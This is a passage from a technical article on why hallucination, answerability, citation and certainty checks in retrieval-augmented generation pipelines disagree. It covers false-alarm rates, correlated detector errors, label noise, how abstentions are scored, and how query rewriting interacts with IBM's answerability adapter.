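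The formula also assumes that the verdict shifts the odds by the same factor at every level of confidence. FRANQ, described earlier, is more flexible because it can use different certainty scores for supported and unsupported claims. But a regression with three weights needs few labelled examples, and a developer can refit it for each product. Refitting seems necessary because the same model needed the verdict on one dataset but not on another.

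### Citations that don't answer the question

A citation component looks for support for each sentence separately, so an answer can have a citation for every sentence without addressing the question.

One of the *Minecraft* questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the retrieved pages predate the item and list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Suppose that the passages also describe how armor works, and that a model writes this invented reply:

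| Sentence | Supported by the passages? | Gives the number asked for? |
|---|---|---|
| Horse armor reduces the damage a horse takes. | Yes | No |
| It comes in leather, iron, gold and diamond. | Yes | No |
| Golden horse armor provides 7 armor points. | Yes | No |

The answerability verdict is "unanswerable", and every sentence in the reply has a citation and a high faithfulness score. All of these results are correct, but the reply is useless and may lead a hurried reader to take 7 as the answer. To catch this, a pipeline would have to compare the reply with the question, which neither the citation component nor the faithfulness check is designed to do. A certainty score might help, since a good one should be low for a reply that never gives the number.

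A real reply from Qwen3 32B was worse. It stated that copper horse armor is not a recognised item and so provides 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor. A poorly designed citation component might cite the list of four materials for the claim that copper horse armor is not recognised, but the absence of copper from that list doesn't show that the armor doesn't exist.

A model can also give a cited answer to a question judged "unanswerable" when the source covers only part of the question. Suppose a customer asks for a pump's weight and warranty period, but the manual gives only the weight. An answerability check that must choose between "answerable" and "unanswerable" will probably choose "unanswerable", yet the model can still give the weight with a valid citation. The ideal reply gives the weight and abstains on the warranty period. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies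 such questions and points out that most related benchmarks score only one answer per question.

Sometimes a model's citations support every step of its answer except the conclusion. For example, a model may cite a passage for the claim that Bob's mother was born in New York, then conclude that Bob was born there. The conclusion may well be true, but the verdict of "unanswerable" is correct because the passages don't establish where Bob was born.

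One of the components may also be wrong. IBM's answerability adapter rejects some questions that the passages do answer, and in those cases a well-cited answer is good evidence against the verdict. But citations can be wrong too. When Danilevsky and colleagues tested the citation adapter on answers from two larger models, its precision was 66% and 70%, so about a third of its citations failed the benchmark's test. The number of citations is therefore a poor guide to which check is right. A better way to tell is to read the passage cited for the sentence that is supposed to answer the question.

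### "I don't know"

Gemma 4 31B gave a better reply to the question about copper armor. It said that the passages did not contain the answer and listed the four materials they did mention. IBM's components would probably handle a plain version of this reply, "I don't know", as follows:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Answerability | "Unanswerable" |
| Certainty | Very low, perhaps 5% |
| Hallucination detection | "Unanswerable" in place of a score |
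| Citation | None |

When a model replies "I don't know" to a question judged unanswerable, a dashboard might show a complete failure, although the model did what it should. The certainty score is low because the component that produces it doesn't count "I don't know" as a correct answer, even though Danilevsky and colleagues acknowledge that it can be the appropriate reply.

This matters if the pipeline acts on the score, for example by sending every reply with a certainty below 30% to a larger model. It would then replace a correct abstention with the larger model's answer, which may be a guess if that model doesn't get the passages. When Llama 3.3 70B received the armor question without the passages, it answered "8". The hallucination result can also cause trouble, since software that expects a number might treat the word "unanswerable" as zero and raise an alarm.

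A developer can avoid both problems by identifying abstentions before applying the thresholds. The answerability verdict is then the most useful of the four results. If it is "unanswerable", the abstention was probably right. If it is "answerable", the model may have missed something in the passages, so it makes sense to try again. The certainty score can't distinguish these cases because it is low in both.

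The same difficulty arises in evaluations. The testing platform in *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) counts a stated lack of information as a pass in its hallucination tests but as a failure in its over-refusal tests. The over-refusal tests use harmless requests that a model ought to fulfil, so the two rules are less contradictory than they sound. But a model that often says "I don't know" will do well on the hallucination tests and badly on the over-refusal tests.

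A single benchmark can also score the same abstention in two ways. Setiawan gives every abstention zero for answer quality, but a separate measure counts it as a success when the passages lack the answer. When a passage has been edited to include an error, that measure counts any answer as a failure, even a correct one. In the *Minecraft* benchmark, an abstention is correct on an unanswerable question and scores zero for accuracy on an answerable one. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise treats an abstention as an error when the model had enough information. IBM's joint score gives full credit for a justified abstention and none for an unjustified one.

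Definitions of abstention vary. Xie and colleagues count replies that offer only partial information or ask for clarification as abstentions, as long as the replies don't commit to an answer.

These choices can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each get 100 questions, 60 answerable from the passages and 40 not. The first model abstains on all 40 unanswerable questions and on 15 of the answerable ones, and answers 42 of the remaining 45 correctly. The second model never abstains. It gets 55 of the answerable questions right, and 12 of the unanswerable ones from memory or luck.

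| Measure | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42 | 67 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 33 |
| Correct answers to answerable questions, plus justified abstentions | 82 | 55 |

The eager model scores better on the first measure and worse on the other two. For a trivia assistant, the 25 extra correct answers may be worth the errors, but a company whose assistant quotes refund terms would probably prefer the cautious model.

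A developer who looks only at abstention can choose a model that declines too many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues also tested Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to decline when the documents don't support an answer. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, more than any of the 40 main configurations, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered from the documents.

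## How often detector errors alone produce conflicts

In the Eiffel Tower and *Minecraft* examples, the checks conflicted even though each was right about its own question. Other conflicts occur because a check is wrong. If the passages answer the question and support everything in the model's answer, the answerability and hallucination checks should both pass, so a conflict means that one of them has raised a false alarm. Even fairly accurate checks produce such conflicts quite often.

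### Two checks on a good exchange

Call an exchange "good" if the question is answerable and the answer is faithful. IBM's answerability adapter wrongly rejected 17.6% of the answerable questions in MT-RAG. For the hallucination adapter, Danilevsky and colleagues published precision and recall but no false-alarm rate. That rate can be derived from the precision $p$, the recall $R$ and the share $h$ of answers that are hallucinated. The adapter correctly flags a share $Rh$ of all answers, so it must wrongly flag $Rh(1-p)/p$. Dividing by the share of faithful answers gives the false-alarm rate $b$:

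$$b = \frac{R\,h\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-h)}$$

The uncertain part is $h$. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, put it at 29.1% across all the question-answering data, but detectors are normally compared on the test set, which has 150 questions and six models' answers to each. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) counts 119 hallucinated answers out of 450 for three of the six models on the test set, or 26%. The same three models hallucinated in 43% of their answers across the whole collection, so the test set seems to be easier than the rest. If the other three models' hallucination rates were lower on the test set by the same proportion, they would add about 41 hallucinated answers, for a total of 160 out of 900, or 18%. The recalls in the RAGTruth paper fit this estimate. For example, 84.4%, 90.6% and 76.9% correspond to 135,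 145 and 123 detections out of 160.

With a recall of 77.4%, the detector correctly flags about 124 of the 160 hallucinated answers. Its precision of 67.6% implies that it also wrongly flags about 59 of the 740 faithful answers, a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

If the two adapters make their mistakes independently, good exchanges divide as follows:

| | Answerability check passes | Answerability check objects |
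|---|---|---|
| Hallucination check passes | 75.8% | 16.2% |
| Hallucination check objects | 6.6% | 1.4% |

Detector errors alone would make the verdicts conflict in about 23% of good exchanges (16.2% + 6.6%). Most of these conflicts, about one good exchange in six, would show the same pattern as IBM's second puzzle, an "unanswerable" verdict next to a well-supported answer.

The 23% is an illustration, because the two error rates come from different datasets. MT-RAG consists of conversations, while the RAGTruth questions are single queries about daily life with three passages each, and an adapter's error rate could differ considerably between them. The estimate of $h$ has a modest effect. The conflict rate would be 21% if only the 119 known answers were hallucinated, and 27% if 29.1% were. With the answerability adapter's lower error rate on SQuADRun, 12.8%, the conflict rate would be 19%.

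A less precise detector would produce many more conflicts. Two thirds of prompted GPT-4 Turbo's alarms on RAGTruth were wrong, and the same calculation gives it a false-alarm rate of about 39%. Combined with the same answerability adapter, it would produce conflicts in 43% of good exchanges.

### Longer answers

The 8% applies to whole answers of the length found in RAGTruth, about 120 words on average. IBM's rule flags an answer if any sentence scores low, so false alarms rise with length. In the table, each supported sentence is again assumed to have an independent 2% chance of being falsely flagged, which gives an answer of $n$ supported sentences a $1 - 0.98^n$ chance of a false alarm. The last column adds the answerability adapter's 17.6%.

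| Sentences, all supported | Chance of a false alarm | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 24% |
| 10 | 18% | 29% |
| 20 | 33% | 39% |

If a team tested its checks on short answers and then asked the model for more detail, it would see more conflicts even if the checks were just as accurate. Conflicts may increase more slowly with answer length than the table shows, because false alarms probably cluster. For example, a hard-to-read passage could cause three false alarms in one answer, while the next ten answers have none. Niu and colleagues found that long answers also contain more real hallucinations, so a developer can't assume the extra alarms are all false.

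Dividing an answer more finely may have a similar effect. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that breaks an answer into claims, checks each one against the passages and flags the answer if any claim fails. In question answering, the detector caught 89.2% of hallucinated answers when it extracted claims sentence by sentence, against 83.0% when it extracted them from the whole answer at once, but precision was lower, at 73.5% against 75.5%.

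### When the errors are related

Independence is a convenient assumption but probably a false one. Let $a$ be the answerability check's false-alarm rate, $b$ the hallucination check's, and $r$ the correlation between their errors on good exchanges. The probability that both raise a false alarm is

$$P(\text{both}) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

and the probability of a conflict is $a + b - 2P(\text{both})$. With $a = 0.176$ and $b = 0.08$, the square root is about 0.103.

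| Correlation | Both checks wrongly object | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 17% |
| 0.64 (the maximum) | 8.0% | 10% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.64 here because the checks have different false-alarm rates. At 0.64, every false alarm by the hallucination check coincides with one by the answerability check, but the answerability check also raises others on its own. A higher correlation alone therefore can't bring conflicts below about 10%.

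When the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the dashboard looks healthier than it would with independent errors, but each check is just as inaccurate. There are fewer conflicts only because the checks more often make the same mistake.

Correlated errors weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose 10% of exchanges have an unanswerable question and an unfaithful answer, and the rest are good. The answerability check flags 89.3% of the bad exchanges, and the hallucination check flags 77.4%. An exchange flagged by both would be bad 85% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 64% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.3 among both good and bad exchanges. That correlation would also raise the share of bad exchanges that both checks pass from 2.4% to 6.3%, with no conflict to draw attention to them.

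The 0.3 is an assumption, since the IBM paper doesn't test both adapters on the same exchanges. Some correlation seems likely because the adapters share a base model. If Granite misreads a table or a double negative with one adapter, it may well misread it with the other. But the adapters' different training data and tasks should make their errors less alike.

Checks that don't share a model can also make correlated errors, because some exchanges are harder than others. Suppose 80% of good exchanges are easy, and the two checks have false-alarm rates of 10% and 4% on them. On the other 20%, which are hard, the rates are 48% and 24%. The overall rates are still 17.6% and 8%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both checks raise false alarms on 2.6% of all good exchanges, nearly twice the 1.4% calculated earlier. The correlation is about 0.12, and replacing one check's base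 model would not remove it.

### Evidence of shared errors

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. One way to make a critical program more reliable is to have several teams write it separately and use the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and each ran on a million test inputs. Most failed very rarely, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for everyone.

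Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 349 models, every pair or almost every pair did so more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. On another, with 71 models, 97.5% of pairs exceeded the chance rate. Two Llama models, one of them a vision model built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Errors were more correlated among models with common characteristics, and also among more accurate models. Replacing two weak checks with two strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that both checks make.

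In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. The paper attributes the failure of voting to correlated errors, which are surely part of the cause, but giving 14 weaker models the same vote as the best one could also lower the accuracy.

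These figures may overstate the problem for free-text answers, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong and often include an option designed to be tempting. Tan and colleagues compared the meaning of free-text answers and found that a Llama model consistently repeated only about a tenth of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. All of these studies tested models that answer questions, so it is less clear how far the results apply to models that check answers, although a checker that shares the answering model's misconception is unlikely to flag it.

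Two checks can miss the same errors because they rely on the same signal. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers to each question from each of four models and tested two measures of how much the answers differed, one based on wording and one on meaning. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, both measures had an AUROC 0.08 to 0.29 lower for errors that the model repeated than for errors that varied. If a developer ran both measures as separate checks, both would mark a repeated error as safe for much the same reason, and no conflict would appear.

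A different model may not repeat wrong answers on the same questions. Two of the four models, LLaDA and Dream, both failed on 347 questions. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 of these, but Dream did so on only 67 of the 248. Dream repeats its errors less often in general, so this doesn't mean it would detect LLaDA's errors.

Human annotators share errors too. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, the shared label was right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, agreement would have raised accuracy to about 92% with two possible labels, and higher with four, because two annotators who are both wrong can choose different wrong labels.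 Agreement probably helped less than this because some sentences are hard for everyone.

### Detectors with the same target

Answerability and faithfulness are different properties, but even detectors that are all meant to measure hallucination often disagree with one another.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of hallucination metric, including word overlap with a source, similarity of meaning, entailment classifiers and GPT-4 as a judge. It used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two metrics rank the answers identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On Begin and HaluEval, two datasets with human labels, most pairs of metrics were weakly correlated or uncorrelated. On Begin, answers that scored well on one metric designed to measure factual consistency tended to score badly with GPT-4 (a moderate negative correlation).

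Two metrics can agree often even when neither distinguishes good answers from hallucinations. On two parts of Begin, the consistency metric and a similarity metric were both right about the same answers more than 80% of the time, because they labelled every answer a hallucination and most answers were hallucinations. The agreement calculated for the IBM adapters can mislead in a similar way. Even if their errors were entirely independent, the adapters would agree on 77% of good exchanges, because each adapter usually passes them.

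The metrics also scored abstention differently. Gemma models often declined to answer. This lowered their similarity scores, because a refusal has little in common with the source, but raised their scores from GPT-4 and an entailment classifier. Comparing Gemma with another model could therefore give opposite results depending on the metric.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that no metric works everywhere, though GPT-4 came closest to human judgement overall. The correlations are weak partly because some metrics compare an answer with the source while others compare it with a reference answer, and because several are old and simple. A comparison limited to recent detectors would probably show more agreement.

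But even current models can disagree widely if the instructions are ambiguous. *Rethinking Evaluation* had to train its annotators to apply one definition, and language models used as judges need the same care. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same 300 answers by Mistral 7B. The prompt asked roughly whether each answer was faithful to a short reference answer. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 answers and Claude flagged 163, so they disagreed on at least 134, or 45%. Human checkers found factual errors in 153 answers. GPT-5.4 flagged all of those, but also 144 of the 147 correct answers, apparently because it counted any detail missing from the reference as a hallucination.

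The researchers then told the judges to accept correct details that the reference didn't mention. GPT-5.4 flagged 176 answers and Claude 157, so the minimum number of conflicts fell to 19. The actual number may be higher, because the totals don't show whether the two flagged the same answers. Much of the original conflict evidently came from a vague criterion, but anyone who saw only the verdicts would have taken it for detector error.

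### Different kinds of error

Some detectors disagree because they are sensitive to different kinds of failure. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three statistics computed from a model's internal activations. They damaged correct answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts in controlled ways. Irrelevant responses answered a different question, incoherent ones repeated themselves with a different number each time, and incomplete ones stopped early. The table gives AUROC values for the most severe version of each fault, with all three subjects combined.

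| Statistic | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Incomplete | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The hidden score measures how widely the activations for an answer's words spread out, and a wide spread is supposed to indicate a hallucination. Its value of 0.03 means that incoherent responses nearly always looked safer than correct ones, probably because repetition narrows the spread. Matrix entropy identified all the incoherent responses. A pipeline with both statistics would get conflicting verdicts on almost every incoherent answer, and the conflict would be a useful sign of what was wrong. But the faults are artificial, and each value comes from the model layer that worked best for that fault, so the differences would probably be smaller in a real product.

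The *Z-number* paper finds a milder version of this in real answers from RAGTruth. It compares an entailment check against the source with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between an answer and ten further samples. SelfCheckGPT was better at detecting clear contradictions of the source, with an AUROC of about 0.73 against 0.67. For subtle additions that the source didn't mention, the entailment check was the best detector tested, at 0.81, and SelfCheckGPT was far behind. A model often repeats such additions across samples, so SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction, while the entailment check can still flag them because they are absent from the source. An answer flagged only by SelfCheckGPT is therefore somewhat more likely to contain a contradiction, and one flagged only by the entailment check is somewhat more likely to contain an addition.

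### New data

Error rates measured on one dataset may not hold on another, so estimates of how often checks will conflict may not hold either. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's activations and had the best published results on RAGTruth. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data. Models hallucinate much more often in the third, so the team built a detector that flags every business description and nothing else, without looking at the answer. For Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP. Within the question-answering task, where this shortcut is useless, ReDeEP's token-based version scored 0.636.

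Detectors did worse on new data. ReDeEP scored 0.50 on the Dolly dataset when its settings were tuned on RAGTruth, compared with 0.62 when they were tuned on Dolly itself. Simple classifiers trained on RAGTruth activations also did little better than chance on SQuAD. A detector that flags half of all answers at random adds no information, but it will conflict with any other check half the time, however accurate that check is.

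These results concern detectors that read activations. Detectors that compare texts may transfer better, but they can have the same problem. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests a score based on how closely each sentence of an answer resembles the retrieved passages. For three Llama 2 models, faithful answers scored slightly higher than hallucinated ones, as intended. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, hallucinated answers scored higher. In one case, GPT-4 added unsupported content to advice on cleaning a laptop keyboard but kept so close to the wording of the passages that the answer got a perfect score. The reversal is suggestive at best, because the differences were small and, if the overall hallucination rates held in the test set, there were only about 6 hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-3.5.

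A change of subject can hurt a detector's performance as much as a change of dataset. In the experiment by Yeats and colleagues, the hidden score detected wrong numbers with an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication questions, but only 0.57 when all three subjects were mixed. Typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a threshold that suited one subject was wrong for another. The team largely fixed this by comparing each answer's score with the scores of copies whose numbers had been slightly changed. For small errors, this raised the AUROC on the mixed questions from 0.56 to 0.96. The method suits numerical answers, but it's harder to see an equivalent for a paragraph about refund terms.

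### Errors in the labels

All the error rates above depend on human labels, which are sometimes wrong. Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth answer and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. Yet when other researchers relabelled 408 of the answers, the number of hallucinated passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled the full test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as before. They used a language model to pick out the 58% of cases where the original label looked doubtful, and two of the researchers reviewed those. The team also developed the detector that does best on the new labels, so an independent check would be useful.

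Detectors still disagree when the labels are better. With the new labels, Yu and colleagues' detector caught 92.0% of the hallucinated answers, while Vectara's commercial detector caught 60.8%. The two must therefore have conflicted on at least 31% of the hallucinated answers, although both are meant to compare an answer with its source. The ranking of detectors can also depend on who did the relabelling. When the team replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 in their detector, F1 rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on the 408 relabelled answers but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on the team's own version of the test set.

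Missing labels also affect the 23% estimate. Suppose the factor of 1.68 applies to the question-answering part, so that 269 of the 900 answers are hallucinated rather than 160. Suppose also that 30 of the IBM adapter's 59 apparent false alarms were on hallucinations that the first annotators missed. The adapter would then have 29 false alarms rather than 59, a rate of 4.6% on the 631 faithful answers, and conflicts on good exchanges would fall to about 21%. But its recall would drop from the published 77% to 57%.

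## How one component changes what the next one measures

The error rates in the previous section are for checks that all examine the same question, passages and answer. In a pipeline, though, an earlier component can change what a later one receives. Danilevsky and colleagues measured this effect for query rewriting and the answerability check.

### Four pipelines

The IBM team ran MT-RAG questions through four pipelines: one with query rewriting, one with the answerability check, one with both, and one with neither. The retriever returned five passages per question, and Granite 3.2 8B Instruct generated the answers. Only the retriever used the rewritten question. The answerability check and the generator received the user's original question and the conversation, so rewriting could affect them only by changing which passages were retrieved.

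In all four pipelines, a judge read the final reply and decided whether it was an abstention. A pipeline without the answerability check could therefore still get credit for recognising an unanswerable question if the generator declined to answer.

| Measure | Neither | Rewriting | Check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on unanswerable questions | 14 | 12 | 47 | 42 |
| F1 on answerable questions | 76 | 82 | 77 | 82 |
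| Answers to answerable questions | 505 | 578 | 455 | 530 |
| Faithfulness of those answers | 75 | 78 | 70 | 73 |
| Joint score | 50 | 57 | 57 | 61 |

The faithfulness figure comes from RAGAS, an evaluation tool in which a language model splits an answer into claims and counts how many the passages support. Rewriting alone gives the highest faithfulness and adding the check lowers it, but the pipeline with both components has the best joint score.

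### The joint score

The joint answerability-faithfulness score gives each question a value between 0 and 1, where $f$ is the faithfulness of the answer:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the question is unanswerable and the pipeline abstains} \\ f & \text{if the question is answerable and the pipeline answers} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, a user asks how long a pump's warranty lasts. There are four possible cases:

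| Passages | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Give the warranty period | Five claims, four of them supported | 0.8 |
| Give the warranty period | "I don't know" | 0 |
| Don't give it | "I don't know" | 1 |
| Don't give it | "Three years", which happens to be true | 0 |

If these were the only four questions in a test, the joint score would be 0.45, or 45 on the scale in the first table. The last case scores 0 even though the answer is true.

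The formula follows a scoring rule from the benchmark. Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, explain that ordinary metrics can't score abstentions properly, because the words a model uses to decline may not match anything in the passages. Their rule also gives zero for any answer to an unanswerable question, which can hurt the score of a system that has only half of IBM's combination. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a contest based on this benchmark. The system rewrote questions but had no special handling for unanswerable ones. It came 23rd out of 26 and 20th out of 29 in the rankings for generated answers, which the paper attributes mainly to that omission.

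### Do the gains add up?

Each component alone raised the joint score by 7 points, from 50 to 57. If the gains added up, both together would give 64, but they gave 61. The interaction effect is the difference:

$$I = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{rewriting}} - S_{\text{check}} + S_{\text{neither}} = 61 - 57 - 57 + 50 = -3$$

The same calculation gives −3 for F1 on unanswerable questions, −1 for F1 on answerable ones, +2 for the number of answers and 0 for faithfulness. A team that looked only at faithfulness would have concluded that the components don't affect each other.

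It is hard to know whether three points is more than noise. Rounding alone allows a true value anywhere from −5 to −1, since each of the four scores could be off by half a point. The paper also reports no error bars, so the sampling error has to be estimated. For $N$ questions, a standard deviation $\sigma$ in the score of a single question, and a correlation $\rho$ between the scores of the same question in any two pipelines, the standard error of the interaction is

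$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{2\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The full benchmark has 842 questions, and $\sigma$ is probably about 0.43. This gives a standard error of 3.0 points if the scores are uncorrelated, 2.1 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.3 if it is 0.8. The scores must be somewhat correlated, because rewriting leaves many questions almost unchanged. The 95% interval runs from about −7 to +1 points at a correlation of 0.5, and just excludes zero at 0.8. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions come from only 110 conversations. The 7-point gains are much more certain, because each is a single difference with a smaller standard error.

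More recent evidence that RAG features interact is also weak. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four RAG features and scored 759 answers on a five-point scale. The largest interaction between two features was −0.12 (95% interval −0.23 to −0.01). Of the eleven interactions tested, only this one had an interval that excluded zero. If the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one such result even with no real interactions. The effect shrank to −0.07 when either of two other language models did the scoring.

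Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied a pair of components much like IBM's: methods that reword or split up the question, and gates that check the evidence or the draft answer. Their first analysis found an interaction in faithfulness, with a p-value of about 4 in ten billion. When a second analysis accounted for differences in question difficulty, the p-value rose to 0.37. They then tested all 20 combinations of the two components on 43 questions, three times each. The p-value was 0.007, but the interaction explained only about 3% of the variance left after accounting for other factors. An interaction between rewriting and checking therefore seems plausible, though IBM's three points would be weak evidence by themselves.

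### Why the gains overlap

The better reason to believe in IBM's interaction is that the pipeline's design should produce it. Katsis and colleagues give the example of a user who is discussing Apple and then types "its address?". If the retriever searches for those two words, it may return passages about addresses in general, and the correct verdict is "unanswerable". If the rewriting step first produces "What is the address of Apple Inc?", the retriever may find the address, and the correct verdict becomes "answerable" even though the user's question hasn't changed.

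With rewriting, the retriever's top five results included 56% of the relevant passages, up from 49% without it. The share rose from 26% to 44% for the 260 questions that depend on earlier turns and barely changed for the rest.

The IBM paper doesn't say how many questions became answerable as a result, but its other figures imply an estimate. Without rewriting, the plain pipeline answered 97% of the answerable questions, and 505 is 97% of about 520. With the check, the figures were 88% and 455, which gives nearly the same total. Assuming that the test used all 842 questions, the following counts reproduce the published scores to within rounding:

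| Estimated number of questions | Neither | Rewriting | Check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered | 505 | 578 | 455 | 530 |
| Answerable, declined | 14 | 12 | 64 | 60 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 26 | 17 | 120 | 83 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 297 | 235 | 203 | 169 |

Rewriting reduced the number of unanswerable questions from about 323 to 252, so the check had fewer to catch. The check added 94 correct abstentions without rewriting but only 66 with it, and wrongly blocked about 50 good questions in both cases. The difference of 28 correct abstentions equals 3.3 points of joint score, which accounts for the whole interaction.

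About three quarters of that loss comes from having fewer unanswerable questions. The rest comes from slightly lower recall, 33% instead of 37%. This difference could be chance, or rewriting may have removed the easiest cases, such as passages that discuss addresses but never mention Apple.

The drop in F1 on unanswerable questions, from 47 to 42, also makes the check look worse than it is. The new mix has fewer unanswerable questions, so F1 would have fallen to about 45 even if the check's error rates had stayed the same.

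Part of the interaction comes from the scoring rule. A correct abstention earns 1, while even a good answer usually earns less because its faithfulness is below 1. With a perfect answerability check and an average answer faithfulness of 0.8, the joint score would be 88 without rewriting and 86 with it, even though 71 more users would get an answer. As the check improves, the measured benefit of rewriting shrinks and eventually turns negative.

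Overlap can be much larger when components do similar jobs. Levy and colleagues tested three retrieval techniques one at a time, and the separate gains implied a combined improvement of 47% in the ranking of retrieved documents. A pipeline containing all three improved it by only 17%. That pipeline also differed from the baseline in other ways, so overlap between the techniques may not explain the entire shortfall. In a similar comparison for faithfulness, the predicted gain was 28% and the best pipeline gained 32%, perhaps because those techniques worked at different stages and overlapped less.

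### Which answers are left to score

The answerability check appears to lower faithfulness from 75 to 70, or from 78 to 73 with rewriting. Danilevsky and colleagues explain that the score fell because the check blocked more questions that the passages could answer, not because the answers got worse.

That explanation works only if a blocked answer counts as zero. The paper describes the faithfulness figure as an average over the answers produced, but the published joint score suggests it is an average over all answerable questions. In the pipeline with only the check, 120 correct abstentions and 455 answers with an average faithfulness of 0.70 would give a joint score of 52. If 0.70 is the average over all 519 answerable questions, the joint score is 57, which matches the published score.

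With the zeros removed, the estimated faithfulness of the written answers is 77 with neither component, 80 with either one alone, and 81 with both, so the check seems to have raised the average. The 50 answers it blocked were weaker than the ones it let through, with an average faithfulness of only about 0.5. But a developer who saw only the published faithfulness row would probably remove the check.

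This kind of selection also affects any detector that runs later. By the estimates above, 37% of the answers written in the plain pipeline were replies to unanswerable questions, compared with 24% when both components were on. If a later detector flagged 77% of these replies and 8% of all others, 85% of its alarms in the plain pipeline would be on replies to unanswerable questions. For the same detector in the full pipeline, the share would be 75%.

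A check can also remove passages. In the experiments by Levy and colleagues, faithfulness was highest with the hallucination and answer-quality gates switched off. These gates can trigger a refinement step that discards evidence. For one question that needed several facts, this step discarded 14 of 15 pieces of text. A faithfulness check run afterwards could correctly mark the answer as unsupported by the remaining text, even though the retriever had found the support.

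### Recall of 89% alone and 37% in the pipeline

The answerability adapter recognised 89.3% of unanswerable questions when IBM tested it by itself on MT-RAG. In the pipeline without rewriting, the figure was 37%. The pipeline's figure also includes questions that the adapter passed but the generator declined. This difference in counting could only raise the figure, so it can't explain the drop.

The unanswerable questions were probably harder. Katsis and colleagues marked relevant passages for 777 of the 842 questions, so at most 65 have no answer in the document collection. If about 323 were unanswerable in the pipeline, the retriever missed an existing answer in roughly four out of five of them. The adapter had to judge the five passages that best matched the question, which are often about the right subject without containing the answer.

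The stand-alone test had a different mix, with slightly more than half of its questions unanswerable, judging by the precision and recall. The IBM team must have either used only a small share of the answerable questions or created extra unanswerable examples, perhaps by pairing questions with unrelated passages. The paper doesn't explain how the team built the test. If it did use unrelated passages, those examples would be much easier to reject.

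Labelling errors may also account for some of the adapter's apparent errors. In the pipeline, the correct label depends on the retrieved passages, and the paper doesn't describe how the team assigned it. If the team looked only for the passages that annotators had marked as relevant, it would have labelled a question unanswerable when none of them was retrieved, even if another retrieved passage contained the answer. A correct verdict of "answerable" would then count as an error.

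Results for newer versions of the adapter in Hugging Face's *Intrinsics for Answerability Classification* make it unlikely that bad labels are the main cause. These versions are for Granite 3.3 models, and the pipeline test again used five retrieved passages.

| Adapter | F1 on unanswerable, alone | F1 on unanswerable, in pipeline | Recall on unanswerable, in pipeline | Recall on answerable, in pipeline |
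|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | 91.2 | 48 | 37 | 89 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.1 | 65 | 60 | 86 |

The larger adapter recognised many more unanswerable questions and lost only three points of recall on answerable ones. That would be unlikely if most of the questions the smaller adapter missed were really answerable, so the smaller adapter is evidently weak on near misses. This weakness didn't show in the stand-alone test, where the two adapters' scores differ by 0.1.

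### Detectors that change the answers

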